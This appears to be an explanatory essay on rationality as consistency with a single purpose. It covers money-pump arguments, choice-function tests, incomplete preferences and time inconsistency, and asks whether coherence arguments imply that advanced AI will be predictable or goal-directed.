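# Rationality as consistency with a single purpose, and whether it makes behaviour predictable

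## The definition, the two claims, and the ideas they need

In economics and decision theory, rationality mostly means consistency. A rational agent makes choices that fit together as if they all served one purpose, whatever that purpose is. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. People who write about it have borrowed this idea of rationality, often loosely, and drawn conclusions from it about how advanced AI systems will behave.

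One loose version appears in *Why will an AGI be rational?*, posted by the user azsantosk on 21 March 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses to mean AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans. Azsantosk calls an agent rational when its "solutions and actions are consistent with some 'purpose'". The better an agent's actions fit a single purpose, the more rational it is, and azsantosk considers humans approximately rational. Azsantosk infers that rationality constrains a system and so makes it easier to predict, "or alternatively", that for any given set of actions, the irrational beings that could have produced it may far outnumber the rational ones.

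The words "or alternatively" join two separate claims, either of which could be true without the other. The forecasting claim is that an observer can better predict what an agent will do if the agent is rational. The counting claim is that most of the agents that could have produced the actions seen so far are irrational. Suppose that two rational agents and a thousand irrational ones fit some record of behaviour. The two rational agents would act differently from each other next, while 990 of the irrational ones would all do the same thing. The counting claim is then true by a wide margin. The forecasting claim is false, at least for an observer who gives every agent equal weight, because learning that the agent is rational turns a near-certain forecast into a 50–50 guess. These numbers are invented, and real cases may look nothing like them, but they show that the two claims need separate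 tests.

Azsantosk goes on to argue that an AI able to modify itself would tend to correct its own biases and so end up rational.

### Five items and ten pairs

A small example makes both claims easier to follow. An experimenter offers a chooser five items, A, B, C, D and E, two at a time. There are ten pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2): AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. The chooser always takes one item from each pair, never declares a tie, and keeps the same tastes throughout.

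The chooser is an agent, meaning anything that selects actions, such as a shopper or a chess program. Its policy is the complete rule for what it does in every situation it could face. Here the policy consists of ten answers, one per pair, including pairs the experimenter never offers. "Take whichever item comes first in the alphabet" is a policy, and so is a list of ten answers chosen by tossing a coin. After three choices the observer has seen three of the ten answers, and prediction means guessing the other seven.

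A chooser prefers A to B if it would take A when it could have either. The definition says "would" because a preference is what lies behind a choice, not the choice itself. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, thought it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with particular choices as evidence for them. They pointed out that choices happen one after another, so each could come from a ranking that lasted only a moment. If a preference were nothing more than a choice, nobody could establish how a person ranks more than two things.

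Preferences are transitive if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Someone who likes plums better than pears and pears better than figs should like plums better than figs. Transitivity does most of the work in the formal definition that Davidson and colleagues gave of a rational preference ranking, which has three conditions:

- strict preference is transitive;
- indifference is transitive;
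- for any two options x and y, exactly one of these holds: the agent prefers x, it prefers y, or it values them equally.

The five-item chooser always answers and never reports a tie, so it can violate only the first condition. If it satisfies that condition, its ten answers form a ranking in which one item beats all four others, another beats three, and so on down to an item that beats none. Only a small minority of the possible patterns of ten answers form such a ranking.

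A utility function turns a ranking into numbers, with a higher number for each outcome the agent prefers. If an agent ranks five items in alphabetical order, the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 9, 8, 2, 0, because only the order matters when outcomes are certain. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the numbers matter too. Davidson and colleagues describe a congressman, Wright, whose bill for federal aid to schools includes a clause denying money to districts that practise racial discrimination. He thinks the bill has one chance in three of passing with the clause and is practically certain to pass without it. He ranks the full bill first, the weakened bill second and defeat last, but this ranking and the odds are not enough to determine what he should do. If the full bill is worth 1 to him and defeat 0, keeping the clause is worth 1/3 on average, so he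 should keep it if the weakened bill is worth less than 1/3 and drop it if the weakened bill is worth more. Two congressmen who share Wright's ranking and his estimate of the odds could therefore act in opposite ways and both be rational, because they could value the weakened bill differently.

That sum follows the expected utility rule, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the standard conditions under which an agent's preferences among gambles follow this rule. The first condition, ordering, requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles and to rank gambles transitively.

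### The money pump

The best-known argument that a failure of transitivity is irrational, and not merely odd, is the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences will pay repeatedly to end up where it began. Davidson and colleagues, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration, presented it using the example of a Mr S. with three job offers. He can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because that difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the rank. Each preference has a decent reason behind it, but together they form a cycle, so whichever job he picks, he would rather have another.

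In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the story with a corrupt dean. The candidate starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant's post, which he prefers. He pays another $20 to move to associate professor, and a third $20 to return to full professor. He now has the job he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

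Gustafsson concedes that the argument in this form has a flaw. A candidate who knows that all three offers are coming can reason backwards. Suppose only the last swap costs money. He knows that at the third offer he would pay to move from associate to full professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor with less money, and he would rather be an assistant professor. So he takes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

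In Gustafsson's repaired version, the dean asks for the money first. The candidate is a full professor. The dean offers to let him keep that post, with no further offers, for a small fee. If he refuses, the dean offers him the associate's post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant's. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers assistant to full. So at the second step he is in effect choosing between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. At the first step he is therefore choosing between paying the fee to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so he pays. This time foresight doesn't help him, because it leads him to pay when he could have kept the same job for nothing by refusing all three offers.

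Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics have disputed both steps of the argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, but transitivity can fail in other ways. For example, someone might be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but still prefer x to z. This gap does not matter for the five-item chooser, because the chooser has no ties. If it takes A over B and B over C but not A over C, it must take C over A, which is a cycle.

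Two other things can make apparently inconsistent choices fit the definition. The first is a change of mind. Davidson and colleagues would withdraw their verdict on Mr S. if he had revised his view of the full and assistant jobs after making his first two choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the conditions as limits on what a person prefers at one moment. The five-item chooser must therefore keep its tastes fixed. The second is redescribing the options so finely that no two choices ever involve the same thing. Without some limit on such redescription, any behaviour fits some utility function, so the definition rules nothing out.

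The money pump also counts against a quick reading of the forecasting claim, because it shows that an irrational agent need not be erratic. The candidate is irrational by the definition, but the dean, who knows his preferences, can predict exactly what he will do at each step and makes money from him as a result. One such case does not refute a claim about rational and irrational agents in general.

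### What this sense of rationality leaves out

Rationality is different from intelligence, which Azsantosk takes to be a "very general ability to solve problems". The chooser that always takes the item nearer the front of the alphabet has no such ability, yet its choices are transitive. Mr S., by contrast, may be a brilliant scholar. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, an essay on AI risk, asks whether systems that grow more intelligent with experience also tend to grow more rational, which would be a trivial question if the two words meant the same thing.

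Rationality in this sense is also separate from having accurate beliefs. A commenter under azsantosk's post worried about conflating the economic sense of the word with "honing epistemics", or getting one's beliefs right. Suppose the five-item chooser wants the sweetest item and wrongly thinks that it is A. Its ten choices can form a perfectly consistent ranking by supposed sweetness, but it will still end up with the wrong item. An observer who knows what it wants, but not what it believes, will predict the wrong choice.

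Consistency also doesn't make an aim good. Davidson and colleagues compared their conditions to logic, which defines what consistent belief requires without specifying what to believe, and they said they did not hope to derive particular values from formal conditions alone. In *A question on rationality*, a LessWrong reader observed that if rationality is the art of steering the future towards outcomes one ranks higher, there can be a rational way to pursue any given value but not necessarily a rational value to pursue. The commenter who worried about "honing epistemics" compared a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips with one that also aims to keep humans alive. By azsantosk's definition, the commenter wrote, the first has the more singular purpose and so is "more rational". One might answer that a single ordering of outcomes can cover both paperclips and people, but that leaves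 open what "single" means.

azsantosk drew the most useful distinction at the end of the discussion in the comments. An agent is irrational if its wants are inconsistent with each other. If its wants are consistent but its actions fail to serve them, it is "merely incompetent, which is something else". This is an improvement, but it changes the definition. The post tests actions against a purpose, so a clumsy agent with one clear goal counts as irrational there but as rational under the later definition. Yet a goal constrains behaviour only as far as the agent manages to act on it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, its wants may be cyclic, or it may want A most and have picked the wrong item the third time. Both of azsantosk's claims are about actions, so they need the stricter sense of "rational", in which the choices themselves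 all fit a single purpose.

### Predictable to whom, and in what respect

The money pump is an argument about how an agent ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative theories, which set a standard for judging decisions, from descriptive theories, which try to explain or predict the decisions people actually make. Azsantosk's first claim uses a normative standard to predict behaviour. This can work. Davidson and colleagues reported that economists had found conditions like theirs a usable basis for predicting behaviour "in certain areas". How well it works depends on who is making the prediction.

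An observer who knows the five-item chooser's full ranking can predict all ten of its choices between pairs. An observer who knows only that the chooser has some ranking, and has no reason to expect one ranking over another, can predict the first choice no better than a coin toss. But after seeing the chooser take A over B and then B over C, this observer can be certain that it will take A over C. Someone who saw the same two choices without assuming consistency could not be certain. A claim about how predictable a rational chooser is must therefore specify what the observer has already seen and what the observer assumes.

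It also has to include the target, which may be the agent's next action or the outcome it finally brings about. Suppose the chooser starts with E, and the other items come up repeatedly in random order, each as a free swap for whatever it holds. An observer who knows only that the chooser is rational and likes A best can be sure that it will finish with A, but can't tell whether it will accept D on the way. By contrast, Mr S.'s department head can forecast every trade, but the job Mr S. ends up with depends on when the head stops making offers.

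## What makes a purpose single

The five-item chooser faced only pairs, but shoppers and diners choose from longer menus, so the exact definition of a single purpose covers menus of every size. Five items make 26 different menus of two or more items, and a choice function records which item the chooser takes from each. The choices fit a single purpose if they have a rationalising ordering, which is one ranking of the items such that the chooser always takes the highest-ranked item on the menu.

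A choice function has a rationalising ordering if and only if it passes a test that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whatever the chooser takes from a menu, it must also take from every smaller menu that still contains that item. For example, someone who orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still order soup when the pie has run out. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) relies on this test, which is quicker than checking every possible ranking against the record, since even five items have 120 rankings.

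A chooser that follows an ordering always passes the test, because the highest-ranked item on a long menu is still the highest-ranked after other items disappear. Conversely, a chooser that passes the test must follow an ordering. Suppose its choices from pairs formed a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The chooser must take something from the menu of all three. If it takes A, the test requires it to take A over C, but it took C. Taking B or C leads to the same kind of contradiction. So the choices from pairs contain no cycle and form a ranking, and the test ensures that whatever the chooser takes from a longer menu ranks above every other item there.

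The test covers only menus from which the person's choices have been observed. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Rationality* that consistent choices from one collection of menus imply nothing about what the person will choose from a menu outside it. To predict that choice, a forecaster has to assume that the consistency extends to the new menu.

### What choices under risk add

When outcomes depend on chance, the things being ranked are gambles, and a ranking alone no longer guarantees that the agent follows the expected utility rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else it takes. As Thornley (2023) states their theorem in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's preferences fit the rule if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

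- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: as already defined, here applied to gambles.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when it would get Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

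Completeness and transitivity give an agent a single ordering of its options, and continuity and independence make it an ordering by expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against these axioms, notes that continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always outranks another. For example, a climber might always take the route with the lowest chance of death, however small the difference, and consider the view only to break ties. She can rank any two routes, and her rankings are consistent. Yet no utility function fits her choices, because no view is good enough for her to accept even a one-in-a-billion extra risk. She has a single purpose in the sense that she has one ordering, but she doesn't meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's stricter standard.

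### Counting the orderings

If a chooser fails the menu test, Kalai and colleagues allow it several orderings and count how many it needs. A set of orderings explains a choice function if, for every menu, at least one of the orderings ranks the chosen item above everything else on that menu. Giving every menu its own ordering would always work, so only the smallest sufficient number is informative. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) describes that number as a "degree of rationality". It is one way to make precise azsantosk's idea that an agent can be more or less rational, with a count of one meaning full rationality.

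Kalai and colleagues' first example comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered steak or chicken chooses chicken, but when frog's legs are also on the menu, he chooses steak. This fails the test because steak was also on the shorter menu, and he didn't choose it there. Two orderings explain his choices. One ranks steak above chicken and applies when the menu includes frog's legs, and the other ranks chicken above steak and applies when it doesn't. The economist Amartya Sen's explanation was that the menu gives the diner information about the restaurant, because a cook who prepares frog's legs may well know how to cook a steak.

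With N options, N orderings are enough to explain the choices, because each option can be put at the top of one ordering. Kalai and colleagues prove that N−1 always suffice. Suppose the chooser takes A from the full menu of five items. Pick any item it did not take, say E, and write four orderings, headed by A, B, C and D, with E second in each. If the chooser takes B from some menu, the ordering headed by B explains it, and likewise for A, C and D. If it takes E, the menu must be missing at least one item, because the chooser takes A from the full menu. If the missing item is C, then E is the best item available in the ordering headed by C, so that ordering explains the choice. The same construction works for any number of options.

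With three dishes, a choice function needs at most two orderings, so the diner already needs the maximum. Needing only two is notable only when the menu is longer. With thirty dishes, a choice function might need 29 orderings, but a diner who uses one ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they aren't still needs two.

Hardly any choice functions are like the diner's. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share needing fewer than N−1 orderings tends to zero as N grows. If N−2 orderings were enough, one could arrange them so that two items, a and b, were not at the top of any ordering. The chooser could then never take a from a large family of menus, because every ordering would rank something else on the menu above it. A choice function filled in at random will almost certainly take a from at least one of those menus. For twenty options, their formula gives a share below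 two in a thousand. So if every choice function counts equally, nearly all of them are as far from having a single ordering as this measure allows.

The count can also make a very orderly chooser look chaotic. Someone who always takes the second-cheapest wine on the list follows a rule that takes one line to state and is easy to predict from. Yet Kalai and colleagues prove that a second-best chooser facing N options needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is 3 for eight wines and 10 for a thousand. If four wines are numbered from cheapest to most expensive, the construction in their proof gives the orderings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. Between them these explain the choice from each of the eleven possible menus, but nobody buying wine has either ranking in mind.

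Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale takes even more orderings. For N candidates it takes more than N − 6√N, so with 10,000 candidates it takes more than 9,400. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, balanced against each other in every choice, would explain this voter better. Their method can't represent that balance because it applies only one ordering to each menu.

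They "fully acknowledge the crudeness" of counting orderings. The explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it uses few orderings and partly because it is easy to say when each one applies, but the count reflects only the first of these. Nor does it measure how often an agent departs from its main ordering. A chooser that follows one ranking except on a single menu out of a million needs two orderings, the same as the diner, who switches on half of all the menus that offer both steak and chicken. The count is therefore good at identifying agents with exactly one ordering and poor at grading the others.

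### One purpose with many parts

An agent can care about many things and still rank its options in a single order. Kalai and colleagues describe two rules for combining morality with self-interest that sound almost the same. In an example, a man can give away all his savings, a tenth of them, or nothing. These options score 10, 5 and 0 for morality, and 0, 6 and 10 for self-interest.

Under one rule, he takes the most moral option unless it would leave him below 3 on self-interest, in which case he takes the most selfish option. If he can give a tenth or nothing, he gives a tenth. If he can also give everything, the most moral option would leave him below 3, so he gives nothing. Adding that option changes his choice between the other two, so his choices fail the menu test and it takes two orderings to describe them.

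Under the other rule, he takes the most moral option if it scores above some moral threshold, and otherwise takes the most selfish one. This always reduces to one ordering, in which the options above the threshold come first, ranked by morality, and the rest follow, ranked by self-interest. The man still has two concerns, but his ranking of any two options no longer depends on what else is available.

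That distinction answers a commenter on *Why will an AGI be rational?* who objected that a pure paperclip-maker would count as more rational than a machine that also protects humans. Suppose the second machine values each human life at a million paperclips. One plan yields 9 million paperclips and no survivors, another 4 million and ten survivors, and a third 6 million and two survivors. To the machine, these are worth 9, 14 and 8 million paperclips, so it ranks the second plan first and the third last, whatever other plans are available. Any fixed exchange rate would give it a single ordering, though perhaps a different one, so both machines are fully rational by the exact definition.

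azsantosk gave a different reply, which was to treat rationality as a spectrum on which an agent is more rational the simpler the utility function that justifies its actions. On that view the objection stands, since paperclips alone take less describing than paperclips and people, and azsantosk accepted that the most rational agents might then be opposed to human values. The commenter called this "rationality as simpletonness" and suggested that an agent which cares about both hunger and thirst is more advanced than one which cares only about hunger. azsantosk was willing to give the idea up for a better one. Simplicity may be worth measuring, but it is a separate property from consistency, and the objection works only if the two are run together.

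*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that incommensurability is a relation among options, not among objectives. A shopper who wants both apples and oranges may rank every possible basket, and may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Two objectives cause trouble only when the shopper cannot compare some baskets.

### Options the agent cannot compare

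Such cases seem common. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life", though people who have them are irrational under standard theory. Robert Aumann thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms, according to *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). Economists can often do without it. Blume and Easley note that general equilibrium theory, which studies how supply and demand balance across all of an economy's markets at once, needs neither completeness nor transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require completeness either, only a weaker condition that rules out cycles containing a strict preference.

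Thornley gives a test that distinguishes being unable to compare two things from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone is offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of cash would make them prefer that pot. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

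A choice function cannot record a gap in someone's preferences, because the chooser has to take something from every menu. Suppose the album's owner is forced to choose and, on a whim, takes the egg over the album, then the album over the egg with a dollar. She also takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, because she prefers to have the extra dollar. Her choices now form a cycle, like Mr S.'s, although her actual preferences do not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational. It also objects that the people whose comparisons train AI systems usually have no way to answer "I can't compare these".

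Gaps also arise when several people must agree. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a two-member committee that holds a pizza and swaps it only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No series of swaps can return them to a pizza they gave up, because every swap they accept makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles work like such a committee, with each member following their own ordering. The smallest number of members needed is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two here. Kalai and colleagues also count orderings, but their chooser uses one at a time,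 whereas a committee consults all of them at every decision.

Wentworth had financial markets in mind. Each trader can have a utility function while the market as a whole has none, because the market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. He conjectured that people are similar, and that human behaviour resembles a negotiation among several parts with different wants.

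Four years later he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would do better to give up some of their vetoes, and that by doing so they would turn the committee into a single maximiser. Their example uses these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
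| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With these vetoes, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. If they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni the other half and never mushroom. David's average utility rises from 2.25 to 2.5 and John's from 1.75 to 2, and the pair now have one complete ordering: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

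If pepperoni offers were instead three times as common as anchovy offers, David would lose anchovy more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. David would give up his veto with probability one third, which keeps the expected amount of anchovy the same and still converts mushroom into pepperoni.

The argument needs a third option that the group cannot compare with either of two options it does rank. Anchovy is that option here. The original committee has no such option, since pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair it cannot compare. By Wentworth and Lorell's own reasoning, it already had a utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to either topping alone and 2 to both, and the committee keeps its current pizza when two tie. Showing that no utility function can represent its preferences requires something like Thornley's extra dollar. If the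 mushroom-lover would still veto a pepperoni pizza with a dollar attached, the committee's preferences really are incomplete.

Even then, the committee may not have to waste anything. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes weak efficiency, in which nobody can pump the system for money, from strong efficiency, in which the system also takes every certain gain. The committee with vetoes is weakly efficient. The contract is meant to make it strongly efficient, and the dispute is over whether the committee could achieve that while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

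Thornley thinks that careful agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid losses. In the standard trap, the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up a dollar worse off. But she doesn't have to make the second swap, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg, so she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley adds that the arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* for the other three axioms all depend on completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps.

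That policy prevents losses but doesn't by itself secure gains such as the exchange of mushroom for pepperoni. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a rule that does both. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. A committee that could see an offer of anchovy followed by an offer of pepperoni would accept both, because that plan is better than keeping the mushroom. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. Their choices also don't gradually fill in all the gaps in their preferences. For agents who don't know what decisions lie ahead, he proves a limit on how much can be filled in, and nothing is filled in if no new options appear.

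Much of the disagreement depends on whether agents plan ahead. Wentworth and Lorell's traders ignore the future when they consider a swap but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, and suggest that it fits cases where a designer or evolution settles an agent's preferences in advance. They also assume that both members expect the same offers, and they present the argument as informal. Their case is therefore strongest for short-sighted agents whose preferences were set with foresight. For agents that plan ahead, Petersen's theorems show that avoiding waste does not require a single ordering. So an agent can be hard to exploit without having one purpose in the exact sense.

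Gaps in an agent's preferences also limit what an observer can forecast. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that stands five metres from hay and five metres from water, in different directions, and cannot compare the two. An observer who knows all of the mule's preferences cannot predict which it will go to until it has taken its first few steps. To predict what Wentworth's committee will choose, the observer needs to know which pizza it already has.

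### A ranking that shifts with time

A person can also have a complete ranking at every moment without having the same ranking throughout their life. The usual example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more gradually. Suppose someone values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Offered $10 today or $15 tomorrow, they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the $10. Offered $10 in ten days or $15 in eleven, they compare about 0.91 with 1.25 and choose to wait for the $15. Ten days later, the $10 is available immediately and the $15 is still a day away, so they now prefer the $10.

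Someone who instead cut the value of a reward by the same percentage for every day of delay would never reverse like this. If waiting an extra day for $15 was worthwhile when the reward was far off, it would still be worthwhile when the reward was near.

At any one moment the hyperbolic discounter passes every test in this section, because dividing by the delay gives each dated reward a number, and the numbers form an ordering. The inconsistency appears only when an observer compares the choices made on the two decision dates, which differ even though both are between $10 on day ten and $15 on day eleven. Kalai and colleagues' method would assign one ordering to each decision date. One could also restore consistency by making the decision date part of each option, but, as usual, the definition would then rule out less.

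This person has learned nothing new, and anyone who knows the formula could have predicted the reversal on day zero. That makes it hard to excuse as a change of mind, which Davidson and colleagues were willing to do for Mr S. The person is also open to a slow money pump. If they hold a claim to the $10, they will pay a little on day zero to exchange it for the $15, and a little more on day ten to change back.

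azsantosk thought that a being with this flaw would probably modify itself, or constrain its later versions, and so become steadily more long-term minded. On day zero that makes sense, because the person would gladly sign away the chance to switch. By day ten the same arrangement is an obstacle to something they want. If the earlier self succeeds, the behaviour will fit one ordering from then on, but only because one of two conflicting rankings got to act first. Nothing in the definition says which of them was the person's real purpose.

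## Why every behaviour fits some purpose, and how the definition can be repaired

The menu test can detect an inconsistent chooser only because the same item appears on more than one menu. Describing outcomes in enough detail can remove every such repetition, and then any behaviour fits a single purpose.

To prove that every behaviour fits some purpose, suppose the five-item chooser picks from each of the ten pairs by tossing a coin, and its choices contain several cycles. Its history is the complete list of the pairs it was offered and what it took from each. A utility function can assign 1 to this exact history and 0 to every other. The chooser's choices score 1 and any others would have scored 0, so it could not have done better. It behaved just like an agent whose only purpose was to produce that list.

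Chance complicates this a little, because one policy can then lead to many histories. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) handles this by giving the agent one point at each step if it does what its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and nothing otherwise. That policy earns every available point, and any other policy earns fewer.

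The money pump argument doesn't show that an agent with a purpose like this is irrational. Mr S. paid the dean $60 to end up in the job he started with, but he may have wanted that exact sequence of trades more than anything else, in which case he benefited from it.

Valuing every outcome equally is an even simpler purpose that fits any agent, because no action is then worse than any other and whatever the agent does is optimal. This matters in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, on which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early paper in 2000. The goal is usually expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximise. A program that looks only for some reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal can return a constant reward every time, without learning anything about the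 agent.

Both of azsantosk's claims fail if purposes can be anything. The counting claim would be false because there would be no irrational agents to count. The forecasting claim would fail because learning that an agent is rational would rule out no policy, and so could not improve a forecast. azsantosk acknowledged the problem in the comments on *Why will an AGI be rational?*, writing that any behaviour can be expressed by some complicated utility function over histories.

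### Unknown wants and unknown beliefs

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can explain anything it does with ordinary wants. *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* (Zambrano, 2004) proves this for agents that maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. The observer therefore doesn't need the tailor-made utility function, which seems contrived because nobody wants to produce one particular list of answers.

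His example is a person who either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home each day. Carrying it in the rain and leaving it at home in the sun are each worth 1, and the other two combinations are worth 0. We can assume that whenever the person is about to leave the umbrella at home, they think the chance of sun is 3/4, so leaving it is worth 3/4 on average and carrying it 1/4. Whenever they are about to carry it, we can assume they think the chance of sun is 1/4, so carrying it is worth 3/4 and leaving it 1/4. Every choice then maximises expected utility, whatever the weather. Even someone who carries an umbrella through ten years of drought is rational by this standard, because we can assume they expect rain each day.

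These beliefs swing suspiciously, which is a reason to limit them, but Zambrano shows that a weak limit still rules out no behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that the person thinks the order of wet and dry days carries no information. The person could still hold one fixed belief about the chance of rain and value the outcomes so that both actions always tie, which makes any sequence of choices optimal. The result fails if the observer also knows that the person began with an open mind about how often it rains. Such a person learns from the weather, so their beliefs settle down and can't change to suit each day's choice. An arbitrary sequence could then be optimal only if the utility function depended on the long-run frequency of rain.

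Zambrano also collects results by other economists on what an observer needs to show that an agent is not maximising expected utility. Larry Epstein pointed out that the observer must see choices from at least two menus while the agent's beliefs stay the same. Kim Border assumed that the observer sees choices from every menu, and showed that a maximiser of expected utility then never picks a gamble when another on the menu is better by the standard of stochastic dominance. A gamble that is better by this standard offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of reward.

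Zambrano compares expected utility theory to other scientific theories, which make predictions only when combined with further assumptions, and he does not conclude that it is empty in practice. He objects to the common complaint that people's behaviour refutes the theory, because that complaint makes sense only if the critic already knows something about what those people want or believe.

### From coherence to goals

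Shah instead criticised an argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments such as the money pump show that an agent which violates the axioms of expected utility follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. A system far more intelligent than people could spot any such failure that they could, so it should look to them like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people fear such maximisers, because a powerful one with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm.

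Shah accepts that the system would look like a maximiser but argues that nothing follows from this, because every system looks like one. He gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Each maximises some utility function and nobody can exploit it, but none of them seems to be pursuing a goal. He thinks an intelligent system need not pursue one either, since it could contain an excellent model of the world that never influences its actions.

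He agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but this doesn't follow from the axioms. In the discussion under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, he wrote that advanced systems will probably pursue goals, because people want goals achieved and know few other ways to get useful work out of AI. He did not base this on the theorem about expected utility, which he called "vacuous" in this setting.

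Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on what an agent actually prefers, not on whether someone could invent preferences to fit its behaviour. If Mr S. wants money and dislikes being cheated, he has lost $60 by his own standards, which gives him a reason to change that a lover of pointless trades would lack. This seems right as an explanation of why an agent might become more consistent, but it is less help to an observer who sees only the behaviour. That observer cannot tell Mr S. from the lover of pointless trades without ruling out some purposes in advance.

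### Limiting what a purpose may refer to

The obvious way to rule out purposes is to restrict what they can be about. Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest shows what this involves. She likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice, so she takes the second largest. If the slices weigh 100 and 150 grams, she takes the 100-gram one. If there is also a 200-gram slice, she takes the 150-gram one. She fails the menu test because she turns down the 150-gram slice when there are two slices but takes it when there are three.

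Her choices become consistent if we describe each slice by whether it is the largest on the plate as well as by its weight. A 150-gram slice that is the largest then counts as a different option from a 150-gram slice beside a larger one. A single ordering now explains everything she does. She ranks 150 grams beside a larger slice first, 100 grams beside a larger slice second, and any slice that would make her look greedy last.

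Allowing a purpose to refer to more than the size of a slice lets a single ordering explain more patterns of choice. Three slices of different sizes make four menus of two or more, and there are 24 ways to choose one slice from each menu (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). If a purpose can refer only to size, a single ordering explains 6 of the 24. If it can also refer to whether the slice is the largest on the plate, a single ordering explains 10, including the guest's pattern. If it can refer to the whole menu, the same slice on a different menu counts as a different option, so a single ordering explains all 24.

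Allowing the middle description seems reasonable, because it picks out something the guest cares about and still supports a forecast. If the host adds a 250-gram slice, she should take the 200-gram one. A description that includes the whole menu supports no forecast. But the guest's choices don't show which description is right. An observer needs other evidence, such as the guest's own explanation or knowledge of how people in her country behave at dinner.

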